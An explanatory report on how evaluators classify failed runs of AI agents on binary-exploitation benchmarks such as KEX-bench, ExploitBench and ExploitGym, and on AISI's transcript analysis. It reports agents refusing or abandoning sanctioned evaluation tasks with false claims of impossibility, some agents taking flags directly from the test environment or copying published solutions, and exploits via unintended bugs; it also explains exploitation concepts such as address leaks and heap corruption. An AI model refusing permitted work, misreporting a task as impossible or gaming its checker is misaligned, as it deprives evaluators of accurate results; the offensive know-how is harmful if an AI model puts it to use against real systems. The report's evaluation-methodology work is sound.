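# Classifying why language-model agents fail at binary exploitation

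## Binary exploitation runs and the transcripts they leave

Binary exploitation means finding a flaw in a compiled program and using it to make the program do something its developers didn't intend, such as revealing the contents of a secret file. Security researchers do it to learn how dangerous a bug is, and attackers do it to break in. Government institutes, AI developers and academic groups now test whether AI agents can do it too. An agent is a language model that works on a task by calling tools in a loop and reading the results. Most of these tests produce a success rate. Agents still fail at much of the work, and researchers have begun to sort the failures by where the agent stopped, what it visibly did wrong and why.

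A compiled program, or binary, is hard to read because compilation removes nearly all the names, types and comments in the source code. In *CyberBinGym*, Wijayadi, Xiao and colleagues (2026) tested agents on binaries from 53 widely used open-source projects, with a median of 2,794 functions per program. To work out what such a program does, an agent has to use a disassembler, which lists the processor's instructions; a decompiler, which produces approximate source code; and a debugger, which shows the program's memory while it runs.

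The relevant flaws are memory-safety bugs, which let a program read or write memory it should not touch. The best-known kind is the buffer overflow, which *Eliminating Buffer Overflow Vulnerabilities*, an alert from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, defines as access to memory outside the buffer that the program set aside. According to *Software Memory Safety* (2023), guidance from the US National Security Agency, the damage ranges from crashing the program at will to changing what it does. Most failed runs by the strongest agents end somewhere between those two outcomes.

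### What a pwn task asks

Evaluators borrow their format from capture-the-flag competitions (CTFs), in which players search a vulnerable system for a hidden text string, the flag. Players call the binary exploitation category "pwn". Typically the vulnerable program runs as a network service in one isolated environment and the agent works in another, so the agent has to attack the service remotely to get the flag. Fujiwara, Nishizaka and Sugiyama, in *Where Do LLM Agents Fail in Binary Exploitation?*, use a randomly generated flag, which an agent cannot remember from a published solution, and allow 60 minutes per attempt.

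A correct flag is good evidence of an exploit, but not proof. Wijayadi and colleagues read the logs of runs that returned the correct flag and threw out any in which the agent had taken it directly from the test environment or used a command feature the target program already offered.

A working exploit usually goes through several stages, and each stage needs the results of the ones before it. Fujiwara and colleagues distinguish five:

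1. Discovery: the agent finds the bug.
2. Verification: the agent confirms the bug with a proof of concept (PoC), an input that triggers it, often visibly as a crash.
3. Address leak: the agent gets the running program to reveal a memory address that the system has randomised.
4. Primitive construction: the agent turns the bug into an exploit primitive, a controlled effect such as reading or writing a chosen memory location.
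5. Goal: the agent uses its primitives to take control and reach the flag.

Other groups divide the sequence differently. Wijayadi and colleagues use four milestones (trigger, memory corruption, controlled primitive, objective), with no separate one for the address leak. *Evaluating Coding Agents on Kernel Exploit Generation* (Jang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) counts the address leak as a separate primitive.

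An agent moves from a PoC to a primitive when it can control what goes wrong in memory, rather than only cause a crash. Jang and colleagues, who test agents on operating-system kernels (the core of the system, with full control of the machine), check for this control automatically. In their Windows tasks, the checking program picks a new memory location and a new 64-bit number each time. The agent gets no credit for a crash and passes only if that exact number ends up at that location.

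### Why one wrong number ruins an exploit

Modern operating systems use address space layout randomisation, which puts the main parts of a program, including the shared libraries of ready-made code it uses, at new random positions when the program starts. On 64-bit Linux, a library can begin at any of about half a million positions or, in some versions, about 268 million. An attacker who guesses the position will nearly always be wrong, and a wrong guess usually crashes the program.

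Hence the address leak. Randomisation moves a library as one block, so distances inside the block stay the same. An exploit that has learned one address can calculate another by adding an offset, the distance between the two:

target address = leaked address + offset

The sum is easy, but it has to be exactly right, and offsets differ between versions of the same library. An offset wrong by eight bytes is normally as useless as one wrong by eight million. The program crashes in both cases, and the crashes can look the same from the outside, so the agent can't easily tell whether it is close.

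The heap, where a running program gets memory in pieces of whatever size it needs, causes a different kind of trouble. The code that hands out the pieces keeps records, often right beside the data, and where it puts a new piece depends on what the program has already taken and given back. A heap bug can damage those records without any visible sign. The program then fails several steps later, with nothing on the screen to explain why. Fujiwara and colleagues regard this kind of hidden state, more than the type of bug, as the agents' main obstacle.

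### What happens in a run

A run is one attempt by one agent at one task. The agent consists of a model and a scaffold, the software that supplies the model's prompts and tools, manages its memory, enforces limits and calls it repeatedly. The UK AI Security Institute's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* describes in unusual detail how these parts fit together. The Institute, a government body that tests AI models, ran nine models released between February 2024 and May 2025 on 71 CTF tasks, ten times each, for a total of 6,390 runs.

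Each run began with a system message of 144 words about the agent's role and tools, followed by a message with the task. Each of the model's replies could contain hidden reasoning, visible commentary and a tool call. The scaffold executed the tool call on a sandboxed Linux machine, added the output to the conversation and called the model again. The agent had five tools: a Python interpreter, a command line, a disassembler, a decompiler and a tool for submitting the flag. Whenever the model replied without calling a tool, the scaffold added an instruction to continue. The run ended when the agent submitted the correct flag, when the conversation exceeded the model's context window (the amount of text it can process at once) or when the model had used 2.5 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write).

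That last limit is the budget, which each group sets for itself. Jang and colleagues stop a run after 200 tool calls on Linux and 300 on Windows. Wijayadi and colleagues nominally allow 1,000 calls to the model, while Fujiwara and colleagues set a time limit. "Ran out of budget" therefore describes different events in different studies. A time limit is hardest on slow, deliberate agents, and a call limit on those that work in many small steps.

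The scaffold also affects the score, sometimes greatly. Jang and colleagues ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 in two scaffolds with the same tools, tasks, prompts and call budget. The model succeeded in 31 of 70 runs in Anthropic's Claude Code and 20 in OpenCode. Claude Code's lead came entirely from the Linux tasks, and OpenCode was ahead by one success on Windows, so the result doesn't show that either scaffold is better in general. But a reader who saw only the OpenCode failures would probably have attributed too many of them to the model.

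### What the transcript contains and what it lacks

The transcript is the full log of a run: the instructions, the model's messages, its tool calls and the tools' outputs. Most of the Institute's transcripts had between 100 and 800 messages, and many contained more than 10,000 words. Some groups keep other records too. Jang and colleagues, for example, store every result from the checking program and, on Linux, also collect the kernel's logs and memory-error reports.

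Even a long transcript can lack the model's reasoning, because some developers do not release the raw text. In the Institute's runs, the hidden reasoning was in a separate field from the commentary, and the scaffold did not pass it back to the model at later steps, so the model lost any conclusion it had reached only there. For some models, the commentary is a poor substitute. One of the nine left more than 75% of its commentary messages empty, so a rater often has to guess how each output led to the next command.

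Transcripts often lack the state of the target's memory too. A transcript contains what the tools printed, so if the agent never inspected the heap with a debugger, it may not show the heap's state when the attack went wrong. Jang and colleagues found that failure rates rise when heap layout, timing or a long set-up hides progress from the agent. These conditions also make progress hard to see for anyone who reads the transcript later.

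### Why pass or fail is not enough

Pass rates show how often agents fail but not why, which is the first reason the UK AI Security Institute's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* gives for reading transcripts. Pass rates for exploitation leave out much of this information because the task is a long chain of steps with a single reward at the end. An agent that finds the bug, leaks an address, builds a primitive and gets the last number wrong scores zero, the same as an agent that never finds the bug.

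Wijayadi and colleagues scored bug-finding and exploitation separately over 100 tasks. OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.6 produced a valid PoC in 88 tasks and an exploit in 20. Claude Code with Claude Opus 5 managed 85 and 6, and Kimi Code with Kimi K3 managed 64 and 0. The exploit score alone would not distinguish Kimi K3 from a model that found no bugs.

Some of these bugs may allow nothing beyond a crash, which probably explains part of the gap, but not all of it. On the 22 tasks that at least one of the three agents exploited, Codex got no further than a crash on 2, Claude Code on 13 and Kimi Code on 17.

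A score of zero on one run is also weak evidence about what the agent can do. Wijayadi and colleagues gave Codex three runs at each of 20 tasks. On average, 11.7% of runs produced an exploit, but Codex exploited 25% of the tasks at least once. One run per task therefore missed, on average, more than half of the tasks Codex could solve.

Scores of zero can have different causes. *Autonomous LLM Agents & CTFs* (2026), which covers web security rather than binaries, gives a clear example. Both agents failed the tasks in which the attack has to run inside a browser, because neither had one. Other failures happened when agents lost track of a long attack as their context filled up. More skill might have solved some of those tasks, but not the ones that needed a browser.

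### Stage, behaviour and cause

A failed run can have three separate kinds of label. A stage label records how far towards an exploit the run got. A behaviour label records what the agent visibly did wrong, such as looping or giving up. A cause label names the reason for the failure, such as missing skill, weak scaffolding or a faulty task.

Raters can often read stage and behaviour from the log, which shows whether the service crashed and how many times the agent sent the same input. They have to infer the cause of a failure. Saying that a run failed because the scaffold was weak implies that it would have gone better with a stronger one, but the log of a single run doesn't show what would have happened with a different scaffold. After analysing its 6,390 transcripts, the UK AI Security Institute still listed determining whether a given behaviour had caused a given outcome as future work.

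Published schemes do not always separate causes, stages and behaviours. *Towards Effective Offensive Security LLM Agents* (2025) introduced CTFJudge, which uses a language model to assign failed CTF runs to one or more of 21 categories. The most frequent category was "Knowledge or Domain Expertise Gap", which is a cause. Next were "Exploit Development Failure", which is closer to a stage, and "Insufficient Reconnaissance", which is mostly a behaviour. An agent that skipped reconnaissance, did not know the technique and therefore never built an exploit could count under all three. Because the categories can overlap in this way, their ranking is a poor guide to which problem is the biggest.

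Explanations in ordinary prose also mix observed behavior with claims about ability. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) describes four models, including Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3-Coder, that each passed only one or two of 12 private exploitation tasks in ten tries per task. It says the models handled multi-step attacks badly, guessed too much because they used debugging tools too little, and were unable to develop techniques beyond the well-documented ones. A reader can check the logs to see how often a model used a debugger, but failed runs alone cannot establish that a model was unable to develop such techniques.

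An invented run shows how the labels come apart.

> An agent has 60 minutes to attack a note-keeping service. After twelve minutes it finds that the service keeps using notes after deleting them, and it confirms the bug with a crash. It then gets the service to reveal a memory address. In its commentary it remarks that the server seems to run a different version of a library from the copy supplied with the task, but it calculates its target with an offset from the supplied copy. The offset is wrong, and the service crashes. The agent sends the same input nineteen times in all. By now the conversation is too long for the model, so the scaffold replaces the early messages with a summary that omits the remark about the library. The agent tries two unrelated ideas. After forty-one minutes it says that the program's protections make the task impossible, and stops.

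The run's stage label is "address leak" because the agent obtained an address but never built an exploit primitive. Its behaviour label is "repeated a failing attempt". A scheme that allows several behaviour labels would also include using the wrong offset, losing a finding and giving up early, all of which appear in the log.

A rater who had to choose one cause would probably choose "missing skill", because the agent noticed the mismatch but used the wrong copy anyway, and a competent human would have rechecked the offset after the second or third crash. But the scaffold deleted the one remark that could have helped the agent correct its mistake, and the same model might have recovered with a permanent notes file. The organisers may also have meant to supply the matching library and packed the wrong file, which would make the task faulty. The agent's hidden reasoning might have shown why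 it kept resending the same input, but nobody saved it. The log fits all three explanations, and an evaluator would have to rerun the task with one thing changed to choose between them.

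## Recording how far a failed run got

An evaluator who can't yet tell why a run failed can usually tell where it stopped and record that as a stage label. Experts can assign the label by reading the log and judging which steps the agent completed. Alternatively, a program can inspect the target and test whether the agent produced a particular effect there, such as a changed value in memory. The automatic test requires a specially prepared target, which expert review doesn't, but it applies the same rule every time, and an agent can't pass it by claiming success.

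### Two experts and 28 challenges

Fujiwara and colleagues had experts read the logs, and published the results as a two-page poster in 2026. They tested Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's Codex CLI with GPT-5.3 on 28 pwn challenges from 11 public competitions, giving each agent up to three attempts per challenge. The competitions were held between September 2025 and March 2026, after both models' training data ended, so the agents were unlikely to have seen the solutions.

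Two evaluators with at least five years' experience in binary exploitation independently read the log of each failed run and identified the last stage the agent had completed. They settled disagreements by discussion. The team discarded runs in which the agent had broken the rules, for example by looking up a published solution.

The table gives the number of challenges on which at least one attempt reached each stage, with Claude Code before the slash and Codex after it.

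| Target | Challenges | Bug found | PoC | Address leak | Primitive | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary programs, no heap exploitation | 10 | 10 / 10 | 9 / 10 | 9 / 9 | 7 / 9 | 7 / 9 |
| Ordinary programs, heap exploitation | 7 | 6 / 6 | 6 / 6 | 1 / 3 | 0 / 4 | 0 / 2 |
| Operating-system kernels | 6 | 6 / 6 | 6 / 6 | 3 / 4 | 3 / 4 | 3 / 4 |
| JavaScript engines | 3 | 3 / 2 | 3 / 2 | 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 | 0 / 0 |
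| Virtual machines | 2 | 2 / 2 | 2 / 2 | 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 |
| Total | 28 | 27 / 26 | 26 / 26 | 15 / 18 | 12 / 19 | 11 / 16 |

Both agents found the bug in almost every challenge and nearly always confirmed it. The largest drop in success came at the next step, leaking an address. When an agent did leak an address, it usually solved the challenge. Claude Code solved 11 of 15 such challenges, and Codex solved 16 of 18. Fujiwara and colleagues call the leak the dominant bottleneck and conclude that address randomisation is still an effective barrier against these agents.

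The breakdown by target suggests a narrower conclusion. On the ten ordinary programs that needed no heap exploitation, each agent leaked an address on nine, so randomisation was hardly an obstacle there. Most of the failures to leak an address were on heap and kernel challenges. On a heap challenge, the agent typically has to use the heap bug to get its address, so an agent that can't control the heap will fail at the leak whatever it knows about randomisation. Runs recorded as stopping at the address leak may often have failed because the agent could not control the heap, though seven heap challenges and six kernel ones are too few to settle this.

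Two patterns dominated the failed runs, although Fujiwara and colleagues give no counts for either. In one, the agent skips a stage and tries to go straight from the bug to full control. Codex did this on a JavaScript engine. It gained control over where the processor would go next, but it had not leaked an address, so it had no valid place to send the processor. The program crashed, and Codex spent its remaining time redesigning the exploit from scratch.

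The other pattern is silent damage to the heap metadata. On one heap challenge, Claude Code triggered the bug correctly and then kept retrying an approach that the damage had already ruled out. A rater would have to label such a run "verification" because the PoC was the last thing that worked. The label therefore counts the PoC as progress, even though it also caused the damage that made every later step fail.

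### A primitive without an address

Codex built a primitive on 19 challenges but leaked an address on only 18, so on at least one challenge it had a primitive without a leaked address. The difference is in the heap row, which has four primitives and three leaks. An agent can therefore reach a later stage without completing an earlier one, so recording only the last stage completed can mislead.

Ranking failed runs by the last stage completed can be misleading. Suppose one run ends with a primitive but no address, and another with an address but no primitive. The first would rank higher, but it may be further from the flag, because a primitive that needs an address is useless without one, and the agent may have to rebuild it after leaking the address. In its attempt on the JavaScript engine, Codex gained control over the processor's next step. That is arguably a primitive, so the run would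 be recorded as reaching the fourth of five stages, even though Codex had to throw that work away.

Recording a separate yes or no for every stage avoids the problem and adds little work, since the raters are already reading the log. The team must have compiled the poster's totals in a similar way, because they show fewer runs with a leak than runs with a primitive. If the team had used only the last stage each run reached, every run with a primitive would also have counted as a run with a leak.

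### Checking the target

Jang and colleagues use an automatic verifier instead of a human rater to check whether the agent has completed each task. Their benchmark, KEX-bench (September 2026), has 45 tasks, each requiring one primitive in an operating-system kernel. Of the 25 Linux tasks, nine require an address leak, six a heap read, four a heap write and six control of the instruction pointer, which holds the address of the next instruction. All 20 Windows tasks require a write to an arbitrary address.

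The Linux verifiers use values that the agent can't know in advance. For a leak, the verifier compares the agent's answer with the kernel's true address, which changes at each boot. For a heap read, it places new random values in memory and waits for the agent to report one of them. For control of the instruction pointer, it picks a random address and searches the kernel's log for a fault at that address.

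Jang and colleagues also tested these verifiers with four genuine exploits and 104 cases that should fail, including fake success messages, programs that only triggered the bug, and correct answers left over from an earlier start. They ran every case three times, and the verifiers gave the expected result in all 324 runs. Few benchmarks document this much testing of their own scoring. The team did not run equivalent tests on the Windows verifier.

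Agents attempted each task in two settings. Both provided a description of the bug and the patch that fixed it, and the easier one also provided a working PoC, which in effect completed the first two stages for them. The strongest combination, Claude Code with Opus 4.6, solved 15 of the 45 tasks without the PoC and 31 with it.

Jang and colleagues use three labels for failures without a PoC. "Incorrect exploit logic" means the agent's code ran but never reached a confirmed vulnerable path. "Crash without primitive" means the agent triggered the bug, or a related kernel fault, but the verifier detected no primitive. "Early termination" means the agent stopped before solving the task or using up its budget. The Linux counts below are for six of the 11 combinations of agent and model individually, and for all 11 together.

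| Agent and model | Failed, of 25 | Incorrect exploit logic | Crash without primitive | Early termination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Opus 4.6 | 11 | 4 | 7 | 2 |
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | 18 | 10 | 8 | 6 |
| Claude Code, Haiku 4.5 | 25 | 22 | 3 | 25 |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 20 | 8 | 12 | 16 |
| Codex, GPT-5.3-Codex | 22 | 8 | 14 | 22 |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 Mini | 24 | 19 | 5 | 20 |
| All 11 combinations | 241 | 174 | 67 | 201 |

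Jang and colleagues warn that the labels overlap, but in the counts only early termination overlaps with the others. The other two add up to the number of failures in every row, on both Windows and Linux, so together they form a stage label with two values that records whether each failed run reached the bug. Early termination is a behaviour label that describes how a run ended, regardless of how far it got. Someone who read the three as competing explanations would conclude from the bottom row that stopping early was the biggest problem, when most of the runs that stopped early had also never reached the bug.

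The bottom row is also misleading because it pools all the models, and the weak ones fail more often, so they account for most of the failures. Across the pool, 72% of the Linux failures never reached a confirmed bug, which makes finding the bug look like the main difficulty. But the stronger models had already reached the bug in most of their failures (7 of 11 for Opus 4.6, 12 of 20 for GPT-5.4 and 14 of 22 for GPT-5.3-Codex). Stage counts should always be listed by model.

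Even Opus 4.6's failures look different on Windows, where only 5 of 19 got as far as a crash. But the Windows tasks differ from the Linux ones in the primitive, the tools, the call limit and the agent's access to source code, and these counts aren't enough to tell which difference was responsible.

### An effect is not understanding

When a verifier accepts an address, this shows only that the agent obtained the right number. The agent may not have understood the bug, or even used it. Fresh random values prevent the agent from replaying an old answer, but they can't rule out that the model remembers a public write-up of the vulnerability, as Jang and colleagues acknowledge.

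A failed check is also weak evidence of ignorance, since one wrong offset is enough to fail it. The check covers only the primitive the benchmark's designers chose. In a separate experiment, Jang and colleagues had Claude Code with Opus 4.6 build new tasks of this kind from known Linux exploits. It produced 16 primitives that passed a verifier, and seven were not on the list human experts had drawn up for the same bugs. So one bug can give an attacker several primitives, and an agent that misses the requested one may have found another.

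An expert who reads the log can give credit for a good plan or an unexpected primitive, but can be misled by the agent's confident commentary, which a verifier doesn't read. Evaluators with the resources for both methods would benefit from using the verifier to establish what happened in the target and the expert to explain how the agent got there.

### Sixteen flags in one browser engine

KEX-bench gives one verdict per task. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) tests for 16 separate effects in every run, so the score shows how far the agent got. Its targets are 41 bugs in V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser, with V8's normal defences switched on. The agent receives a description of the bug, along with the patch that fixed it, but no PoC.

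The 16 effects, which Lee and Brumley call flags, fall into five tiers:

- Coverage (two flags): the agent's input makes V8 run the code that the patch changed.
- Triggering (three flags): the input makes the vulnerable version fail in a way that the fixed version does not, or sets off a memory-error detector.
- Engine primitives (four flags): the agent controls memory inside V8's sandbox, a fenced-off region meant to contain the damage from bugs.
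- General primitives (five flags): the agent learns addresses outside the sandbox (three flags), or reads and writes memory there (two).
- Control (two flags): the agent redirects the program, then runs code of its own.

Agents can submit any number of times and keep every flag they earn. The checker executes each submission three times, with a different memory layout and new secret values each time, and awards a primitive only if all three executions succeed. A run lasts at most 300 turns, where a turn is one round of the model's thinking plus one tool call. Each model had three runs per bug, and the table counts the bugs on which at least one run earned a flag in the tier. The table lists the two control flags separately.

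| Model | Coverage | Triggering | Engine primitives | General primitives | Redirects program | Runs own code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 41 | 37 | 35 | 21 | 18 | 18 |
| GPT-5.5 | 41 | 27 | 13 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40 | 23 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 41 | 24 | 12 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 41 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A pass-or-fail test of code execution would have given Mythos Preview, which was not public at the time, a score of 18 and every other model zero. The flags show that Kimi K2.6 stopped at crashes, while Gemini 3.1 Pro gained controlled access to memory on 16 bugs but never escaped the sandbox. Coverage is nearly useless as a stage here because the agent is given the patch, which shows where to look.

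In Lee and Brumley's data, agents do not always earn the tiers in order, although the paper describes each tier as strictly enabling the next. In one successful Mythos Preview run that they trace in detail, the agent had all four engine primitives before it earned the flag for a crash. Bugs in V8's optimising compiler often make it produce wrong code without any immediate memory error, so the checks for triggering tend to miss them, and an agent can trigger such a bug, detect that it has done so and still get no credit.

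The paper also states that Mythos Preview meets no boundary inside the ladder, and puts its chance of moving from engine to general primitives at close to 1. But this covers only the 21 bugs on which the model did reach general primitives. It reached engine primitives on 35 bugs, so it made that step on 60% of them. The share is lower when counted by run, since 99 runs reached engine primitives and 41 reached general ones. This was the model's biggest drop between steps on the ladder.

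The rule about three memory layouts had a large effect. In the main experiment, Lee and Brumley found 429 submissions with a hard-coded address that the agent had either leaked earlier or guessed. None earned credit for it, because the addresses had changed by the next round. An expert reading the logs might well have labelled some of those runs "address leak", with good reason, because the agent had learned a real address at some point. The automatic checker credits only a leak that the exploit can repeat. Stage counts from human readers and from verifiers are therefore not directly comparable, even where the stage has the same name.

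### Runs that fail with the flag in hand

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) starts the agent after discovery and verification, with a working PoC for each vulnerability, and scores only the final result. The benchmark contains 898 real vulnerabilities, of which 520 are in ordinary programs, 185 in V8 and 193 in the Linux kernel. To succeed, the agent has to run unauthorised code that retrieves a secret flag, and an AI judge has to agree that it used the bug it was given.

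With defences off and two hours per task, Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 tasks, GPT-5.5 on 120 and GPT-5.4 on 54. No other model succeeded on more than 15. The benchmark gives no partial credit, which Wang and colleagues list among its limitations.

*ExploitGym* counts a run as a failure if the agent captures the flag through a bug other than the intended one. GPT-5.5 captured 210 flags, 90 of them through a different bug, and Mythos Preview captured 226, 69 of them through a different bug. Usually the agent came across a stronger flaw close to the one it was studying. Less often, it decided that the given bug was hopeless and went looking for new ones. On a stage scale like that of Fujiwara and colleagues, these runs would count as reaching the goal. Both verdicts are valid, because an attacker doesn't care which bug worked, while a developer who wants to know how dangerous one particular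 bug is learns little from an exploit for another. A stage label therefore has to specify the bug it refers to.

Most of the other failures have no stage label, though the researchers read some of the transcripts. Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro frequently stopped early after judging a bug unexploitable. GPT-5.4 refused 36 tasks on safety grounds, and GLM-5.1 refused 23. Those runs also reached some stage, but that stage doesn't measure the model's skill.

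### Is the address leak still the bottleneck?

The poster's finding is based on Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3, which newer models have since replaced. It doesn't hold everywhere even for Opus 4.6, which solved six of the nine leak tasks in KEX-bench and eight of the 16 Linux tasks that required other primitives, using the same scaffold and no PoC. The comparison is only approximate, because Jang and colleagues chose bugs that permit a leak and gave the agents a kernel debugger. With the same tools, GPT-5.4 solved one of the nine leak tasks and four of the other 16. So the leak can be the hardest step for one model and the easiest for another on the same tasks.

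The ExploitBench counts come closest to answering this for newer models. GPT-5.5 reached the tier that contains the address leaks on only two of the 41 bugs, and Mythos Preview reached it on 21. Of the bugs that reached each tier, both models lost the largest share at the step into this one. But that step requires an agent to escape V8's sandbox as well as learn an address, and the tier count combines the two. The published flags for individual runs could separate them.

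*ExploitGym* reran the tasks that each model had solved, this time with standard defences switched on. The defences stopped most exploits, but a smaller share of those from stronger models. Mythos Preview still solved 45 of its 157 tasks, GPT-5.5 solved 21 of its 120, and GPT-5.4 solved 3 of its 54.

Address randomisation can't account for the whole drop in successes, because in each group of targets the researchers switched on another defence with it, such as the sandbox in V8. They also reran only successes, and since success varies from run to run, some tasks would have dropped out even with no defences. Some of the surviving exploits got past randomisation without a conventional leak, for example by altering only part of an address already in memory. A rater who treats the leak as a compulsory stage would have to call those runs incomplete, although they worked.

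Later evidence is mixed. *Aftershock* (2026) reports agents that go from memory-safety bugs to higher privileges on Android, with kernel address randomisation and several other production defences in place. *No, Your Tools Are Not Enough* (2026) describes an agent on a hardened Linux kernel that still needed a human expert at critical steps. The agent struggled to choose a primitive. It tried well-known techniques and learned that one didn't suit the kernel's memory allocator only when it hit an error, whereas the expert could rule out mismatches beforehand. The paper also notes that a widely reported AI exploit of FreeBSD, another operating system, didn't have to defeat kernel address randomisation, which FreeBSD leaves off by default. Successes like this therefore don't show whether agents can get past the bottleneck.

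The strongest model of May 2026 seems to have been able to obtain an address leak on some bugs, but to have still been stopped on many by the leak or the sandbox. Performance since then is harder to judge. Wijayadi and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 and Opus 5, but their four milestones don't include the leak, so their counts can't confirm or refute the poster's findings.

### One stage, several causes

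Lee and Brumley try to infer why runs stopped from where they stopped. They argue that the public models stalled because of a limit in their reasoning. The stalled runs ended with widely varying numbers of turns left, whereas they would have clustered at 300 turns if the budget had been the problem. This is decent evidence against a shortage of turns, but it doesn't show that reasoning was the limit, because a run may also end early if the model stops trying or the scaffold fails.

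The stage a run reaches may understate what the model can do. The paper's second experiment reran the models with a scaffold that occasionally reminded them to submit what they had, concentrate on the best remaining option, and keep going, but gave no technical help. GPT-5.5 went from reaching engine primitives on 13 bugs to 22, so for some of those bugs the lower stage in the main experiment was not the limit of its ability. Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 16 to 8, but its connection to the provider also failed about three times as often, which cut runs short and would have looked like a loss of skill to someone who saw only the flags.

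The stage a failed run reaches also depends on its time limit. In *ExploitGym*, 36% of GPT-5.5's tasks and 24% of Mythos Preview's were still running at the two-hour limit. When given six hours each, Opus 4.6 made almost all its progress in the first half hour and levelled off at about 15 successes, while Mythos Preview was still adding successes after two hours and had reached no clear plateau by the end. The stage recorded at two hours was therefore mostly where Opus 4.6 had got stuck, but often just where Mythos Preview had run out of time. Fujiwara and colleagues also found that longer attempts solved more of their challenges.

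The call limit mattered less in KEX-bench, at least on Linux, where only 17 of the 195 failed runs that started from a PoC had used 90% or more of their calls. Recording the remaining budget beside each stage label would let readers distinguish runs that had nearly used up their budget from those that failed with plenty left, and most scaffolds already log this information.

As with Wijayadi and colleagues' tasks, the bug may allow nothing beyond a crash. Wang and colleagues have no known exploit for many of their tasks, and they accept that some may be impossible. Experts may not be able to identify such bugs in advance. Lee and Brumley report cases in which experienced exploit researchers expected a bug to yield much less than Mythos Preview got from it. In one case, Lee and the original exploit's author had already discussed the route the model took and rejected it as too complex to work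 reliably.

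## Runs that end in refusal or giving up

A stage label shows how far an agent got, but not whether it was still trying when the run ended. Some agents decline the task on safety grounds, others decide it can't be solved, and some simply stop. They all score zero, the same as an agent that works on the exploit until its budget runs out.

An evaluator can separate four endings. In a refusal, the agent declines some or all of the task because it treats the work as harmful or forbidden. An agent that is unable to do the task has not refused it. *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout*, a guide to transcript software from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), makes the same distinction. In a resignation, the agent makes an attempt and then claims that the task is impossible, asks for help or hands the work back to the user. In the third ending, the agent stops with budget left,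 so its run ends without the flag before it reaches any limit. In the fourth, the agent exhausts the budget and the scaffold cuts the run off at a limit.

| Ending | Evidence in the log | What can mislead a rater |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Text that declines on grounds of safety or policy, or a policy warning from the model's provider | The refusal may be inside a tool call, or come after a long stretch of real work |
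| Resignation | A claim that the task is impossible, a request for help or a closing summary, with few tool calls afterwards | The agent may start working again later |
| Stopped with budget left | The scaffold's record of how the run ended, and the unused tokens, calls or time | A crashed scaffold or lost connection also ends a run early |
| Exhausted budget | A record of which limit the run reached | The agent may have stopped working on the task long before |

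Refusal and giving up describe what the agent did, while stopping early and exhausting the budget describe how the run ended, so one run can have a label of each kind. KEX-bench's early-termination label doesn't distinguish agents that refused from agents that gave up.

### AISI's 6,390 transcripts

AISI looked for these endings in the 6,390 runs described earlier, which used a private set of tasks ranging from novice to expert level. The nine models came from two developers, which AISI calls A and B. AISI numbers each developer's models from oldest to newest, so the latest are A4 and B5. Each solved 55% of the tasks at least once, two to four times as many as the models from early 2024.

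None of the agents could end a run by giving up. The system message told them to work without user input and to be tenacious, and the scaffold prompted them to continue whenever they stopped calling tools. Every failed run therefore ended at the token or context limit, even if the agent had spent most of the run refusing. The researchers had to read the messages to find out what had happened.

AISI began by reading a sample of failed transcripts from ten tasks, looking for software bugs and signs that the set-up was limiting the models. B4 and B5 refused tasks or set off policy warnings. A1, B2 and B3 made a genuine attempt before saying the task was impossible, telling the user what to do, asking the user for help, or summarising their progress and making no more tool calls. AISI calls this both an "eventual soft refusal" and "resignation". The second term is clearer because safety rules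 play no part in this behaviour.

The next step was to compute counts, which didn't require reading the transcripts. Transcripts with fewer than 100 messages were mostly successes. About 30% of B4's transcripts had around 800 messages, and 95% of the model's messages in those were some form of apology and refusal. B4 usually typed the refusal into the tool for submitting flags. It called that tool about 60,000 times in 710 attempts, or roughly 85 times per attempt.

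B4 typed its refusals into the submission tool, so one of AISI's other checks missed them. AISI measured the share of each model's messages that contained a tool call, which would be close to 100% for a model that followed the scaffold's instructions. B1, B2 and B3 scored below 75%, but B4 scored close to 100% because its refusals counted as tool calls. AISI found the problem only when it counted each tool separately. B4 barely used the command line or Python on seven of ten tasks that no model solved.

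Message length was a useful sign that a model was giving up. A1, B2 and B3 wrote messages with a median length of nearly 1,000 characters, compared with 100 or fewer for the other models. AISI's plots of the ten unsolved tasks show that long messages became more frequent as the runs went on, and that tool calls tended to disappear where long messages clustered. In one message, A1 began "My dearest friend" and blamed the failure on missing program files. B2 thanked its reader for taking part and said goodbye. But this sign is useful only for models that tend to write long messages. B5 left most of its messages empty, so it could give up without writing a long one.

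AISI then searched the transcripts for fixed phrases. A standard refusal sentence appeared in 30% of B4's transcripts and 10% of B5's, and a usage-policy warning appeared in 31% of B5's. AISI's shorter post about the study attributes the 10% and the policy warnings to two different agents and omits B4's 30%. A reader who saw only that post would think the highest refusal rate was 10% rather than 30%.

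### What the language-model scans add

Last, AISI used GPT-4.1 to scan ten failed transcripts from each model. It checked one message at a time for a given statement, such as "the task can't be solved with the information provided", or an equivalent. AISI had first tried giving it whole transcripts, but the results were less reliable. Checking for one statement across the 90 transcripts cost about £30.

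In B1, B2 and B3, between 20% and 60% of messages said the task was unsolvable, asked for more information or gave the user instructions. In A4 and B5, almost no messages matched any statement.

The earlier checks, by reading and by message length, pointed to A1, B2 and B3, while the scans pointed to B1, B2 and B3. The evidence is therefore good for B2 and B3 but depends on the method for A1 and B1. The scans may have missed A1 because its flowery farewells didn't match the fixed statements well. B1 tended to repeat itself, so a single hopeless sentence could take up a large share of its messages.

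B5 produced almost no matches in the scans, but 10% of its transcripts contain a refusal sentence. Both results can be true because the scans give the share of messages that match, while the phrase search counts a transcript if the sentence appears even once. One refusal among 400 messages is 0.25%, which would be too small to see on AISI's chart. The scans support the claim that the newest models rarely gave up for long stretches, but they don't show that B5 seldom refused.

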